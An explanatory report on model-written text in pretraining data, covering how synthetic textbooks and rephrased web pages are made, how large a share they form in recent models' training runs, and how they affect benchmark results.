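# Model-written text in pretraining data, and how it lets one AI model shape the next

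## What is synthetic pretraining data?

Synthetic pretraining data is text that one language model writes or rewrites and that developers then use to pretrain another. Pretraining is the first and longest stage in building a language model, when the model learns most of its vocabulary, facts and habits of expression from an enormous body of text. For years, people wrote almost all of that text. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the sources grew from collections of books and Wikipedia to hundreds of gigabytes of web pages, and then to most of the web that a crawler can reach. Most recently, developers have added model-written text, including textbook chapters, reworded web pages and step-by-step solutions to problems.

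### Predicting the next token

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More precisely, it predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Most English words are a single token, but a twelve-word German sentence in the textbook is 27.

Their running example is the fragment "So long and thanks for". The model gives a probability of 0.44 to "all" as the next word, 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To generate text, a program draws one of these words at random, weighted by probability, adds it to the fragment, and runs the model again on the result.

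Training applies the same procedure to text that already exists, so there is always a correct answer: the word that actually comes next. The penalty for a prediction is the cross-entropy loss, which Jurafsky and Martin reduce to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. For a stretch of T tokens, the loss is the average:

L = −(1/T) × Σ log p(correct next token | all tokens before it)

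Suppose the training text continues "all the". The model gave "all" a probability of 0.44, so the loss on that token is 0.82 (using natural logarithms). It gives "the" a probability of 0.77 after "So long and thanks for all", for a loss of 0.26. The average loss over the two tokens is 0.54. If the text had continued with "that" instead, the loss on the first token would have been 2.53. After each batch of text, the training program slightly adjusts the model's weights, which are its internal numbers, to lower the average loss. Pretraining repeats this process over trillions of tokens.

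The formula is the same whoever wrote the text. In model-written text, though, the correct answer is a word drawn at random according to the writing model's probabilities, rather than a word a person chose. Suppose a model with the four probabilities above has written many passages that begin "So long and thanks for". A new model trained on them reaches its lowest possible average loss on the next word, about 1.21, by giving the four words those same probabilities. If it gave each of them 0.25 instead, its average loss would be 1.39. The gap between a model's average loss and the minimum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, which is zero only when the two match. Next-token training on model-written text therefore pulls the new model's probabilities towards the old one's.

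In practice, the old model's influence on the new one is less direct, because the old model usually writes in response to a prompt, often one containing a human document, and developers mix its output with human text. Rare words may also be missing from the sample entirely, which is one reason for concern about model collapse, the loss of rare content over generations of training on model-written text.

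### The stages of training, and their sizes

A model fresh from pretraining is called a base model. It continues text and makes a poor assistant. Jurafsky and Martin give an example from early work on GPT. When a user asks the model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it continues the text reasonably, but with another request of the same kind, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old.

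Post-training turns the base model into one that responds to instructions. Developers train it on instructions paired with good responses (instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning). They also train it on pairs of responses to favour the kind a judge preferred. They use a form of reinforcement learning too, rewarding the model for correct answers to problems that can be checked, such as mathematics problems.

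Many developers now add a stage called midtraining between pretraining and post-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and provisionally defines it as an intermediate phase of training on more specialised data, such as code, mathematics and text formatted as instructions, with some general text mixed in. The phase is smaller than pretraining and larger than post-training.

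An appendix to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives token counts for two small open models, the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 7B and Hugging Face's SmolLM3.

| Model | Pretraining | Midtraining | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.93 trillion | 150 billion | 45 billion |
| SmolLM3 | 8 trillion | 3.2 trillion | 37.5 billion (unique tokens) |

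Post-training is less than 1% of the total in both rows. The midtraining figures differ so much largely because they count different stages. SmolLM3's figure includes two later stages of base-model training as well as training on long documents. Olmo 3's consists of 100 billion tokens of midtraining proper and 50 billion of long documents, according to *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). An older NVIDIA model, Nemotron-4, had 8 trillion tokens of general pretraining and 1 trillion of midtraining, according to the survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025). Recent runs can be much longer, and NVIDIA describes a pretraining corpus of 25 trillion tokens in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026).

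Token counts exaggerate the gap in effort between base-model training and post-training. The larger Olmo 3 model, which has 32 billion weights, took about 47 days of base-model training and about 9 days of post-training, though the 9 days include repeated runs to find good settings.

### Kinds of synthetic data

Training text is synthetic if a model wrote or rewrote it, regardless of which training stage uses it. The synthetic share of a training run is the fraction of tokens processed during training that come from such text. Developers produce synthetic text in several ways, and some also enters their training data without anyone planning it.

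One way to make synthetic pretraining data is to have a model write about each topic on a list. In the lecture *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining* (2026), NVIDIA researcher Tramel traces the first serious attempts at synthetic pretraining to Microsoft's Phi models of 2023, whose developers generated textbooks from scratch. Kang and colleagues use a simple version of this method in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). They draw keywords at random from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and prompt a model such as Mistral-7B to write something like a textbook chapter on each, with definitions, worked examples and perhaps exercises. Everything in the chapter except the keyword comes from the model, including any mistakes.

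Rephrasing starts from a whole document. A developer gives a model an existing page and has it produce the same content in another form. Here is an invented sentence of the sort one finds on a forum:

> so up in Denver (1600m!!) your water boils at like 95C cos the air's thinner, pasta takes forever lol

And here is a rephrased version:

> In Denver, which lies about 1,600 metres above sea level, the lower air pressure makes water boil at roughly 95 °C instead of 100 °C, so pasta takes longer to cook.

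The rewritten version keeps the city, the altitude, the temperature and the pasta, but loses the forum writer's voice. It also adds 100 °C, which isn't in the original. That figure happens to be correct, but a wrong one would have entered the training data the same way.

Rephrasing can do much more than tidy a text. Niklaus and colleagues use prompts that turn a web page into a list of frequently asked questions, a table followed by a question about it, a step-by-step tutorial, or a mathematical word problem with a worked solution. A word problem about boiling pasta in Denver would need numbers and a situation that the forum post doesn't contain, so the line between rewriting and composing is blurry. In a borderline case, Ettinger and colleagues built an Olmo 3 dataset by taking 7,500 existing mathematics problems and generating 100 new, similar ones from each, with solutions in code and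 then conversations about those solutions.

A reasoning trace is text in which a model works through a problem step by step before answering. For one portion of the Olmo 3 midtraining data, the team generated puzzles with a program, collected traces from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, and kept only those whose answers a second program could confirm. Because this check covers only the final answer, a trace that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning would still pass.

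Finally, web crawlers collect model output that people have posted on websites and forums or committed to code repositories. The filters that Jurafsky and Martin describe remove duplicates, boilerplate, and adult or toxic material, and favour pages that resemble good reference works, but they don't select by authorship. The Olmo 3 team crawled part of its web text between September 2024 and June 2025. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) lists 173 billion tokens of code from GitHub, with a cut-off of September 30, 2025. Chatbots and coding assistants had been in wide use for years by then, so both collections very probably contain model-written text. The developer didn't choose the model or prompt that produced this text, and usually can't tell which documents contain it.

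Developers also use models to select human text, which falls outside the definition. Niklaus and colleagues, for instance, take their source pages from a web collection with educational-quality scores that derive from Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta. The high-scoring pages are still human text, so a count of synthetic tokens leaves them out, even though a model's judgement helped select them for the next model's training data.

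### Generators, predecessors and successors

The model that writes synthetic text is the generator. More broadly, an earlier model that helps produce training data is a predecessor of the later model that trains on it, and the later model is its successor. In open projects, the generator is often a small model or one from another developer, so "predecessor" doesn't necessarily mean a company's previous flagship model, although in some cases it may.

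Niklaus and colleagues test generators with 135 million to 27 billion weights, and their default has 1 billion, which is tiny by current standards. Ettinger and colleagues relied on outside models for much of their midtraining data. They used Alibaba's Qwen models to rewrite mathematics pages and code, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to turn Reddit threads into multiple-choice questions. They sometimes chose a model because of licensing. They liked an existing dataset of rewritten mathematics pages, but its makers had used Meta's Llama, whose licence would have required anyone training on the data to put "Llama" in the new model's name. So they ran the same prompt over the same pages with Qwen3, and the data picked up Qwen3's habits instead of Llama's. The result was longer than the original dataset, which they attributed to Qwen3 being slightly "chattier".

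Model-written text can also pass through several developers before it reaches a new model. The midtraining data in *EngGPT2* (2026) consists entirely of published reasoning datasets. The largest portion, 46%, is a post-training dataset from the Olmo 3 project that itself contains synthetic reasoning traces, so EngGPT2 was trained partly on model output that came through another project's dataset. Jurafsky and Martin note that outsiders don't know the details of how companies train closed models, so it is hard to say how often one flagship commercial model writes pretraining text for the next.

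### What "influence" can mean

Until recently, an earlier model shaped a later one mainly in post-training, by writing sample responses for instruction tuning or judging which of two answers was better. Jurafsky and Martin say this judging can be done by humans "or by another LLM". The base model had learned mostly from text written by people. When pretraining data includes model-written text, an earlier model helps shape the base model too. This text can cover subjects beyond arithmetic and code. *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, for example, lists a synthetic pretraining collection that covers factual recall and moral scenarios.

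When an earlier model also writes pretraining text, it may influence its successor much more, because it now contributes to the stage where most of the learning happens. But its influence may hardly grow if rewording human pages changes little besides their style. The answer depends partly on what one counts as influence.

The easiest way to measure earlier models' influence on a new model is to count the tokens they wrote. If models had written a fifth of the pretraining text for Olmo 3 7B, that would be about 1.2 trillion tokens, roughly 26 times as many as in all of its post-training data. By this measure, the earlier models' influence would have increased greatly.

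However, the share of tokens that the generator wrote doesn't measure how much the successor learns from it. A successor trained on the tidy sentence about Denver learns a boiling point that it could have learned from the forum post. The generator contributed only the phrasing and the 100 °C. To isolate that contribution, an experimenter would have to train one model on the original pages and another on the rewritten ones, with everything else the same, and compare the two.

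Influence can also mean that an earlier model's writing changes how the finished assistant behaves, including which answers it gives, which requests it refuses and which values it acts on. This meaning matters most for safety, and token count is a poor guide to it. A trillion tokens of reworded encyclopaedia articles might not change how the assistant treats people, while a few thousand documents might be enough to change its behaviour if they cover something people rarely write about, such as how an AI system should behave when nobody is checking its work.

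## How much pretraining text is written by models, and why?

Among developers that publish figures, the synthetic share of recent pretraining runs ranges from zero, at least by intention, to about 40%. The amount of synthetic text has grown much faster than the share. Microsoft's phi-4, from 2024, had a synthetic share of around 40%, according to Tramel, and drew on some 400 billion model-written tokens. By early 2026, the data supplier for an open model called Trinity Large had generated over 8 trillion tokens, twenty times as many, and that model's synthetic share was about the same.

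### What developers disclose

The phi-4, Qwen3 and Nemotron-CC rows below are second-hand, taken from Tramel's slides. The Trinity Large row combines figures from *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) with an account by DatologyAI, the company that prepared the data. The other rows come from the developers' own reports: *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), from the coding-model company Poolside; *Nemotron 3 Ultra*; Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*; and *Motif 3* (2026). A dash marks a missing figure.

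| Model or dataset | Total tokens | Synthetic tokens | Synthetic share | Kind of text and generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-4 (2024) | – | 400 billion | 40% | Composed text, including problems built from code |
| Nemotron-CC, a dataset (2024) | 6.3 trillion | 1.9 trillion | 30% | Reworded web pages, from a generator with 12 billion weights |
| Qwen3 (2025) | – | "trillions" | – | – |
| Trinity Large (February 2026) | 17 trillion | about 7 trillion | about 40% | Reworded web pages, code and multilingual text |
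| Laguna XS.2 (April 2026) | over 30 trillion | about 4 trillion | 13% | Reworded documents and more elaborate compositions |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (June 2026) | 20 trillion | – | Part of a web category that makes up 46%, plus other sets | Reworded web pages, questions and answers; Qwen3 models wrote several sets |
| MAI-Thinking-1 (June 2026) | 30 trillion | None by design | 0% by design | – |
| Motif 3 (August 2026) | 12.5 trillion | – | Part of the 70% that comes from NVIDIA, plus in-house text | NVIDIA's synthetic sets and some in-house examples |

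These figures mix the amount of text a developer generated with the amount a model trained on. Poolside reports both for Laguna XS.2. Synthetic text made up 13% of the model's 30 trillion training tokens, or 3.9 trillion, and came from a pool of about 4.4 trillion generated tokens, so on average the model saw each generated token a little less than once. The pool had reached 6 trillion tokens by the time Abdin and McHardy (2026) described the work at a conference in *The Messy Reality of Scale*, but a bigger pool doesn't by itself mean that synthetic text will make up a bigger share of the next model's training data.

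The link between the two is the number of passes. Suppose a pool holds S synthetic tokens, which the model sees a times each on average, and H human tokens, which it sees b times each. Then:

synthetic share = aS / (aS + bH)

Phi-4's training data included 400 billion unique synthetic tokens, which made up 40% of the tokens it trained on, counting repeats. That implies a run of 1 trillion tokens if the model saw each synthetic token once, or 5 trillion if it saw each one five times.

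The synthetic share of the pretraining data is harder to estimate for NVIDIA's recent models. The biggest category in the Nemotron 3 Ultra data is web crawl, at about 49% of the first 15 trillion tokens and 38% of the last 5 trillion, or 46% overall. This category includes both filtered human pages and pages reworded by models. Other categories also contain synthetic text, including question-and-answer sets in the style of fine-tuning data, so 46% is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the synthetic share. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes much the same categories for a smaller model.

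Some synthetic datasets are tiny compared with the full pretraining run. NVIDIA's *Stage 0*, a guide to pretraining Nemotron 3 Super, lists a set of multiple-choice questions at about 1.6 billion tokens, compared with 25 trillion for the whole run. Qwen3-235B wrote the questions, DeepSeek-V3 wrote the solutions, and a majority vote decided the answers. A small part of an American model's pretraining data therefore came from the models of two Chinese developers.

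Motif 3's developers drew on every part of the Nemotron pretraining collection that NVIDIA had released, and the text they kept makes up about 70% of their corpus, or nearly 9 trillion tokens. Much of that is human text that NVIDIA collected and filtered. But the collection also includes the moral-scenario questions from Nemotron 3 Ultra, for which one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models wrote the step-by-step reasoning. Motif 3's corpus therefore includes Qwen3 text that came through NVIDIA, which a reader couldn't tell from the headline numbers.

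None of these figures covers OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, write that the labs are "obviously" using synthetic data widely, but they give no figure. The share in a leading closed model may not be close to Trinity Large's or Laguna's.

### Trinity Large, worked through

Arcee AI trained Trinity Large with the computing company Prime Intellect. The model is a mixture of experts, a design that sends each token through only a small part of the network. It uses 13 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token.

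Sirovatka and colleagues divide the 8.3 trillion tokens of synthetic text into about 6.5 trillion of web text, 1 trillion of multilingual text and 0.8 trillion of code. DatologyAI made most of it by rephrasing good human-written documents. The finished mix held 20 trillion tokens in three phases of 13, 4 and 3 trillion, with more code, mathematics and science in the later phases. Arcee trained on 17 trillion of these tokens and kept the phases in nearly the same proportions, at roughly 11, 3.4 and 2.6 trillion.

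Sirovatka and colleagues give the number of synthetic tokens generated, 8.3 trillion, and the size of the mix, but they don't say whether all the generated tokens went into it. DatologyAI, which built the dataset, describes it on a customer page as 20 trillion tokens, including over 8 trillion synthetic tokens "paired with 12 trillion curated web tokens". The page is marketing, but its figures add up to the full 20 trillion, which indicates that all the synthetic tokens were used.

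In *Insights from Multilingual Curation* (2026), DatologyAI's researchers call the 20-trillion-token corpus "part of" Trinity Large's pretraining data. If Arcee had added human text from elsewhere, the model-written share would be lower. That seems unlikely, because Sirovatka and colleagues credit DatologyAI with curating all of the pretraining data.

So the mix was about 40% synthetic, or 41.5% using the itemised total. If Arcee sampled evenly, the model trained on about 7 trillion synthetic tokens. The synthetic share could have been as high as 49% if the 3 trillion skipped tokens were all human text, or as low as 31% if they were all synthetic, but proportional sampling makes both extremes very unlikely.

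Repeated passes can move the synthetic share much further than that without anyone generating more tokens. With one pass through each of the same two pools, 8.3 trillion synthetic tokens and 11.7 trillion tokens of human text, the share is 41.5%. Going through the human text twice and the synthetic text once would lower it to 26%, while doing the reverse would raise it to 59%.

### Microsoft AI leaves it out

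Microsoft AI, by contrast, used no text from language models to pretrain MAI-Thinking-1, a larger mixture of experts with about 1 trillion weights, of which 35 billion are active for each token. It pretrained the model on 30 trillion tokens of public and licensed human text, including books, news, academic papers and code, then midtrained it on another 3.55 trillion tokens. It tried to remove AI-written pages from the material it collected. It also avoided open training datasets. This matters because model output entered Motif 3 through such datasets.

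This is a striking choice from the company that made phi-4, and the main reason is control. Microsoft AI's principle is that "capabilities should be learned, not inherited". It concedes that a model picks up skills faster by distillation (training on another model's output), but argues that these skills are less steerable and less robust, which becomes a problem during long runs of reinforcement learning. It therefore started reinforcement learning from a model with no prior exposure to reasoning traces. It also wants data that business customers can trust.

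The argument about control could be tested by applying the same reinforcement learning to two base models that differ only in whether their pretraining data included synthetic text. If the argument is right, the model pretrained only on human text should keep improving for longer. MAI-Thinking-1 alone can't confirm this, however well it performs, because there is no otherwise identical model pretrained with synthetic text to compare it with.

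Microsoft AI reports that the model scores 97.0% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, 87.7% on the coding test LiveCodeBench v6, and 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, which has models fix problems in real software. It describes the model as competitive with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 across many tests. These are the company's own results, and other models have since surpassed it, but they show that a developer can still build a strong reasoning model without deliberately including synthetic text in its pretraining data. Tramel ends his lecture by claiming that synthetic pretraining is "the way frontier models are built", which is too strong if it means that developers have no alternative.

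Comparing Microsoft AI's model with Trinity Large gives weak evidence that synthetic data saves computation. DatologyAI reports that the reasoning version of Trinity Large scored 96.3% on the same mathematics test, almost the same as Microsoft AI's model. Microsoft AI used about five times as much computation to train its base model (roughly 7 × 10²⁴ operations against 1.3 × 10²⁴, by the usual approximation of six operations per active weight per token). But the two models differ in nearly everything, both had extensive post-training, and a test on which both score above 96% can't separate them well.

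### Text that nobody planned

A developer that tries to keep model-written text out of its pretraining data can still end up with some, because web crawlers pick up chatbot output. If 1% of MAI-Thinking-1's pretraining tokens were model-written text that slipped through, that would be 300 billion tokens, three quarters as much synthetic text as phi-4 was trained on. Developers who add synthetic text deliberately can also end up with more than they added. If a tenth of the 12 trillion curated web tokens in Trinity Large's mix were model-written, its synthetic share would be 46% instead of 40%.

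Researchers who want to measure this have to run a detector over a sample of pages, and detectors make mistakes in both directions. If p is the true fraction of model-written pages, d the fraction of those that the detector catches, and f the fraction of human pages that it wrongly flags, then the fraction it flags overall is:

flagged = d × p + f × (1 − p)

If 5% of the pages in a sample are model-written, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of human pages will flag 6.4% of the sample. About 30% of the flagged pages will be human-written. When model-written pages are rarer, false positives can make up most of the flagged pages.

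Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing tools, reported in 2025 that 2.5% of the web pages it checked were purely AI-written and 71.7% were a mixture of human and AI text. A detector that wrongly flagged 2.5% of human-written pages would produce the first figure even if the web had no AI-written pages. The second figure doesn't show how much of each mixed page was AI-written. A mixed page might be a human essay with a few AI-corrected sentences, or a generated article with a human's name and introduction added. Depending on how one counts these pages, the model-written share of the sample's text could be a few percent or more than half.

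Page counts also don't translate directly into training tokens. A corpus contains pages from many years, most of them from before chatbots existed, and quality filters keep some kinds of page far more often than others. Polished AI-written articles may pass these filters more easily than messy forum threads. If so, the training data from a given period would contain a higher proportion of model-written text than the web pages from that period.

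### Why developers generate it

Developers now train models on far more tokens per weight than the optimum given by the 2022 Chinchilla scaling law. Under that law, the best use of a fixed amount of training computation is about 20 tokens per weight, or about 1.4 trillion tokens for a model with 70 billion weights. Developers exceed this because they train a model once and then pay to run it billions of times, so training a small model for longer is cheaper overall. Tramel fits a line through recent models and gets about 614 tokens per active weight. MAI-Thinking-1 is at about 860, and Trinity Large is at about 1,300. Laguna XS.2, which has only 3 billion active weights according to Poolside's *Laguna a deeper dive*, is at about 10,000.

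The supply of human text hasn't kept up. Tramel puts the usable text in Common Crawl at about 15 trillion tokens after filtering. He adds 1 to 2 trillion from social media and forums, if developers pay for a licence, and 0.1 to 1 trillion from publishers of news, books and academic work. The total is 16 to 18 trillion, which is less than several runs in the table used. Developers can repeat text, but by his account ordinary models start to perform worse after about four passes. Mixtures of experts do so after about two, because each part of such a model is trained on only a fraction of the tokens and overfits sooner. Two passes would provide 32 to 36 trillion tokens, just about enough for today's longest runs but not for much longer ones.

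These totals depend heavily on what counts as usable, though, as Poolside's experience shows. For its first model, Laguna M.1, it filtered the web strictly and then found that its best material was repeated too often in training. For XS.2, it discarded only the pages it was confident were noise, about a quarter of the total, and ranked the rest. This recovered about a third of the high-quality documents that its older rules had thrown away. The pool for both models came to about 27 trillion unique tokens, which includes some synthetic text but is still well above Tramel's estimate for Common Crawl.

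Poolside used rewriting alongside the looser filters. Abdin and McHardy describe an experiment in which the team compared training on repeated human documents with training in which rewrites replaced some of the repeats. The rewrites helped consistently, although Abdin warned the audience not to read much into the exact numbers. Tramel cites a similar result from the team behind Kimi K2, a Chinese open model, in which training once on each of ten rewrites of a text worked at least as well as training ten times on one rewrite. These developers use synthetic documents partly to train the model on the same material again in different words.

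Some text is scarce because people never wrote much of it or never put it online, and filtering can't fix that. For its work on Indian languages, NVIDIA had a model translate English web documents into twelve languages and also converted the results into Latin script, according to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). These translations and natural text in Indian languages together made up 10% of a further 100-billion-token training run. Earlier tests had shown that 10% brought substantial gains and that larger shares added progressively less. Most of the English originals came from Nemotron-CC, which is itself 30% synthetic, so some of the translations may be of text that another model had rewritten.

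Developers also generate text to raise particular benchmark scores. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA built legal datasets and tested them by continuing a smaller model's training for 100 billion tokens. Average accuracy on LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks, rose from 64.6 to 74.7. In another trial, NVIDIA generated questions modelled on the training portions of public benchmarks. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, rose from 30.8 to 41.9, while the mathematics average barely changed. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* says the generator was never exposed to the held-out test questions, but practice on the test format probably still accounts for part of the GPQA gain.

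Generating synthetic text adds relatively little to the compute needed for pretraining. Tramel's rule of thumb is that generation takes two operations per generator weight for each token written, while training takes six per model weight for each token. Writing the 1.9 trillion synthetic tokens of Nemotron-CC with a 12-billion-weight generator takes about 4.6 × 10²² operations. Training an 8-billion-weight model on the whole dataset takes about 3.0 × 10²³, so generation adds roughly 15%. A developer can also reuse the text for later models without generating it again. The rule leaves out reading the source page, which takes about as much compute per token as writing, and any output that a filter later rejects, so the real figure could easily be double.

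Tramel estimates that generating a billion tokens with a 3-billion-weight model costs $14 to $35 on NVIDIA's H100 chips and $0.75 to $3.70 on the newer B200. At the H100 prices, generating as much text as Trinity Large's 8.3 trillion tokens would cost between about $116,000 and $290,000. That looks low. DatologyAI's generation cluster peaked at 2,048 H100s, and at $3 an hour per chip, $290,000 would pay for only about two days at that size. Tramel labels his prices as estimates, and he works for NVIDIA, which sells the chips. But even if his estimates are too low by a factor of ten, the cost is small for a company that can afford to pretrain a large model.

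The last reason is that better data has improved models before. Patel and Han tried to separate the contribution of data from that of model design between 2019 and 2025. For each year, they took a published model recipe and a public text corpus. The earliest pair was GPT-2's design and a 9-billion-token collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the latest was Olmo 2's design and a heavily filtered web crawl. They then trained models on combinations of these recipes and corpora and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the computation needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model design reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent.

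The models in this experiment were very small. The largest took 10¹⁹ operations to train, about 130,000 times fewer than Trinity Large by the approximation above. Patel and Han suspect that data quality matters less at scale, because a big model has the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well, and strict filtering forces a developer to train repeatedly on what's left. They also point out that much of the work on model design went into making large training runs possible, and a comparison of small models can't show that benefit.

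Patel and Han didn't test synthetic data. Their factor of 12.0 helps to explain why developers put so much effort into data, but the measured gains came largely from collecting and filtering web text, and there is a limit to how many times a developer can filter the same internet. They say they have no particular reason to think synthetic text will fail to extend the supply. If it does fail, they expect the main source of progress in pretraining to stall.

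## How are synthetic textbooks and rephrased web pages made, and do they help?

Adding either kind of synthetic text to human text can improve a small model, though rephrased pages do so more reliably than textbooks. The size of the improvement depends heavily on what researchers measure. Much rephrased text is written as questions and answers, which is good practice for benchmarks, so benchmark scores probably overstate the gain. But in some experiments the trained models also get better at predicting ordinary human web pages, which practice at answering questions wouldn't explain.

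### Textbooks from a list of topics

People write some of the topic lists for synthetic textbooks, and programs build others from keywords or outlines in web pages. The developer turns each topic into a prompt. The prompt usually also specifies a type of text and an audience, because a model given the same instruction thousands of times tends to write very similar chapters. For "boiling point", one prompt might ask for a chapter for ten-year-olds, another for a lesson for trainee cooks, and another for exercises for chemistry students. The model writes the texts, and a simple program then removes obvious failures, such as chapters that repeat themselves. The chapters can be short; those of Kang and colleagues averaged about 450 tokens, roughly a printed page.

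*Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (Maini, Dorna and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to TinyStories, a 2023 experiment that trained very small models on simple stories written by GPT-4. Microsoft's early phi models, which followed, had fewer than 2 billion weights, were trained on a mix of synthetic text and raw web text, and beat models up to ten times their size. Those larger models differed from phi in other ways too, so the result doesn't show how much the textbooks contributed. Phi-4's developers later argued that synthetic text helps reasoning most in long training runs, where more web text adds little. According to Kang and colleagues, they also acknowledged weaker factual grounding and a greater risk of made-up facts.

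Hugging Face's Cosmopedia is an open version of the same idea. It contains over 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories, which Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B model wrote from prompts based on web text. The latest edition has about 27 billion tokens. Cosmopedia makes poor training data on its own. A model that Niklaus and colleagues trained on it averaged 10.33 on their benchmarks, against 13.77 for one trained on DCLM, a well-filtered collection of human-written web pages. Cosmopedia does better when mixed with web text. Maini and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion weights on 40% Cosmopedia and 60% lightly filtered web text, and its average accuracy was 58.6%, compared with 56.6% for web text alone.

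To test where the benefit comes from, they also trained small models on 20 billion tokens, half of them from good web pages. Accuracy was 47.1% when the other half was Cosmopedia, 46.7% when it was plain summaries of those same web pages, and 45.5% when it was the same pages a second time. A model with 8 billion weights wrote the summaries using a three-sentence prompt. So most of Cosmopedia's benefit in this test could have come from packing information into fewer tokens, and little of it seems to have depended on knowledge from Mixtral.

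### Rephrasing, step by step

Rephrasing high-quality pages produces better training data than rephrasing ordinary ones, but the difference is small if the rest of the training mix is good. Maini and colleagues combined high-quality pages with rewrites of the same pages and got 49.2% accuracy. Replacing those rewrites with rewrites of ordinary web pages gave 48.6%, and replacing them with the original ordinary pages gave 45.6%. Rewriting can therefore make use of pages that a filter would discard.

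The next step is writing the prompt, where the published methods differ most. WRAP, which Maini and other colleagues proposed in 2024, prompts a small model to rewrite each page in a style such as Wikipedia's or as a series of questions and answers. NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC uses five prompts. One produces up to eight varied questions with answers, and the others produce a condensed version, a Wikipedia-style paraphrase, a list of facts, and a passage of textbook prose. REWIRE, a 2025 method from another group, prompts Llama 3.3 70B to treat the page as a rough draft, write out how an expert would think about improving it, and then produce the improved text. BeyondWeb, from Maini and colleagues' 2025 paper, combines question-and-answer formats with changes of style and structure, but the paper doesn't give the full recipe.

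The generator then runs over millions or billions of pages. Some prompts are meant to keep its output close to the source, such as Nemotron-CC's prompt for textbook prose, which forbids adding or altering details. Other prompts, such as requests for a word problem, practically require it to invent material.

After generation, a developer can check the output for completeness and faithfulness to the source, but it's impractical for people to read more than a tiny sample. Niklaus and colleagues print examples from their dataset, FinePhrase, that show the kinds of errors that can remain. In one, the generator turned a page about the Los Angeles architect Paul Revere Williams into a table of his celebrity clients, followed by a question. The table lists seven names, but the answer, supposedly drawn from it, lists eight. Their mathematics prompt turned the same page into a question about who Williams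 was, with a short biography as the solution and no calculation.

Finally, the developer mixes the rewrites with human text. The proportion varies from study to study, with WRAP's developers suggesting half and half.

### Comparing the formats

Until recently, each of these methods used its own generator, source pages and baseline, so nobody could tell which part of a method mattered. Niklaus and colleagues changed one part at a time. They trained models with 1.2 billion weights on 21 billion tokens, normally half synthetic and half human. The human text and the pages to be rewritten both came from the pages in FineWeb, Hugging Face's web collection, that scored highest for educational quality. The default generator was the 1-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 3. They averaged the results of twelve benchmarks, grouped into six categories.

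Four new formats beat every collection of human-written web text tested. The table gives the overall averages and the scores on three benchmarks: ARC (school science questions), SQuAD v2 (questions about a supplied passage) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene).

| Training text | Average | ARC | SQuAD v2 | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM, human text only | 13.77 | 15.26 | 42.56 | 9.25 |
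| High-scoring FineWeb pages only | 11.82 | 17.31 | 34.54 | 7.51 |
| FineWeb and mathematics problems | 15.31 | 20.73 | 53.81 | 7.68 |
| FineWeb and tables with a question | 14.83 | 22.76 | 47.37 | 7.38 |
| FineWeb and FAQs | 14.45 | 21.57 | 50.20 | 7.70 |
| FineWeb and tutorials | 14.30 | 21.34 | 45.49 | 7.71 |

Of the older prompts, only Nemotron-CC's question-and-answer prompt clearly beat DCLM, scoring 14.58. REWIRE's prompt scored 13.72, about level with DCLM, and simple paraphrasing in the style of Wikipedia scored 13.14. Scores from repeat runs of the same recipe had a standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.49, so the ranking among the four new formats is somewhat uncertain.

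Removing human text lowered the average score from 14.30 to 12.32 for tutorials, from 14.45 to 13.12 for FAQs, and from 14.83 to 13.74 for tables. The average for mathematics problems barely changed, from 15.31 to 15.20. HellaSwag scores fell in all four formats, to between 6.05 and 6.99. Niklaus and colleagues conclude that rewrites lack the variety of natural language that commonsense tasks depend on.

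They also note that even the mixtures score below DCLM on commonsense tasks. The gap comes mainly from the FineWeb pages, which score only 7.51 on HellaSwag by themselves, compared with 9.25 for DCLM. Adding synthetic text hardly changes that score. A developer who wanted better commonsense scores could start by choosing different human-written pages. When Niklaus and colleagues combined tutorials with DCLM instead of FineWeb, HellaSwag rose to 8.87 and the overall average stayed at 14.32.

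They also varied the share of synthetic text, this time generating it with SmolLM2, a Hugging Face model with 1.7 billion weights. Averaged over the four formats, the score was 15.1 with 10% synthetic text, 16.4 with 50%, and between 16.7 and 16.8 from 60% to 90%, so any share above half seems to work about equally well.

### Knowledge or practice for the test?

Most of the gain over DCLM comes from two of the twelve equally weighted benchmarks, ARC and SQuAD v2. They account for 1.39 of the 1.54 points by which the mixture beats DCLM in the mathematics format, and 1.03 of 1.06 points in the table format. In the FAQ and tutorial formats, the mixture did worse than DCLM on the other ten benchmarks taken together. SQuAD v2 tests short answers to questions about a passage, and a model trained on billions of tokens of questions with short answers has had a lot of practice at that.

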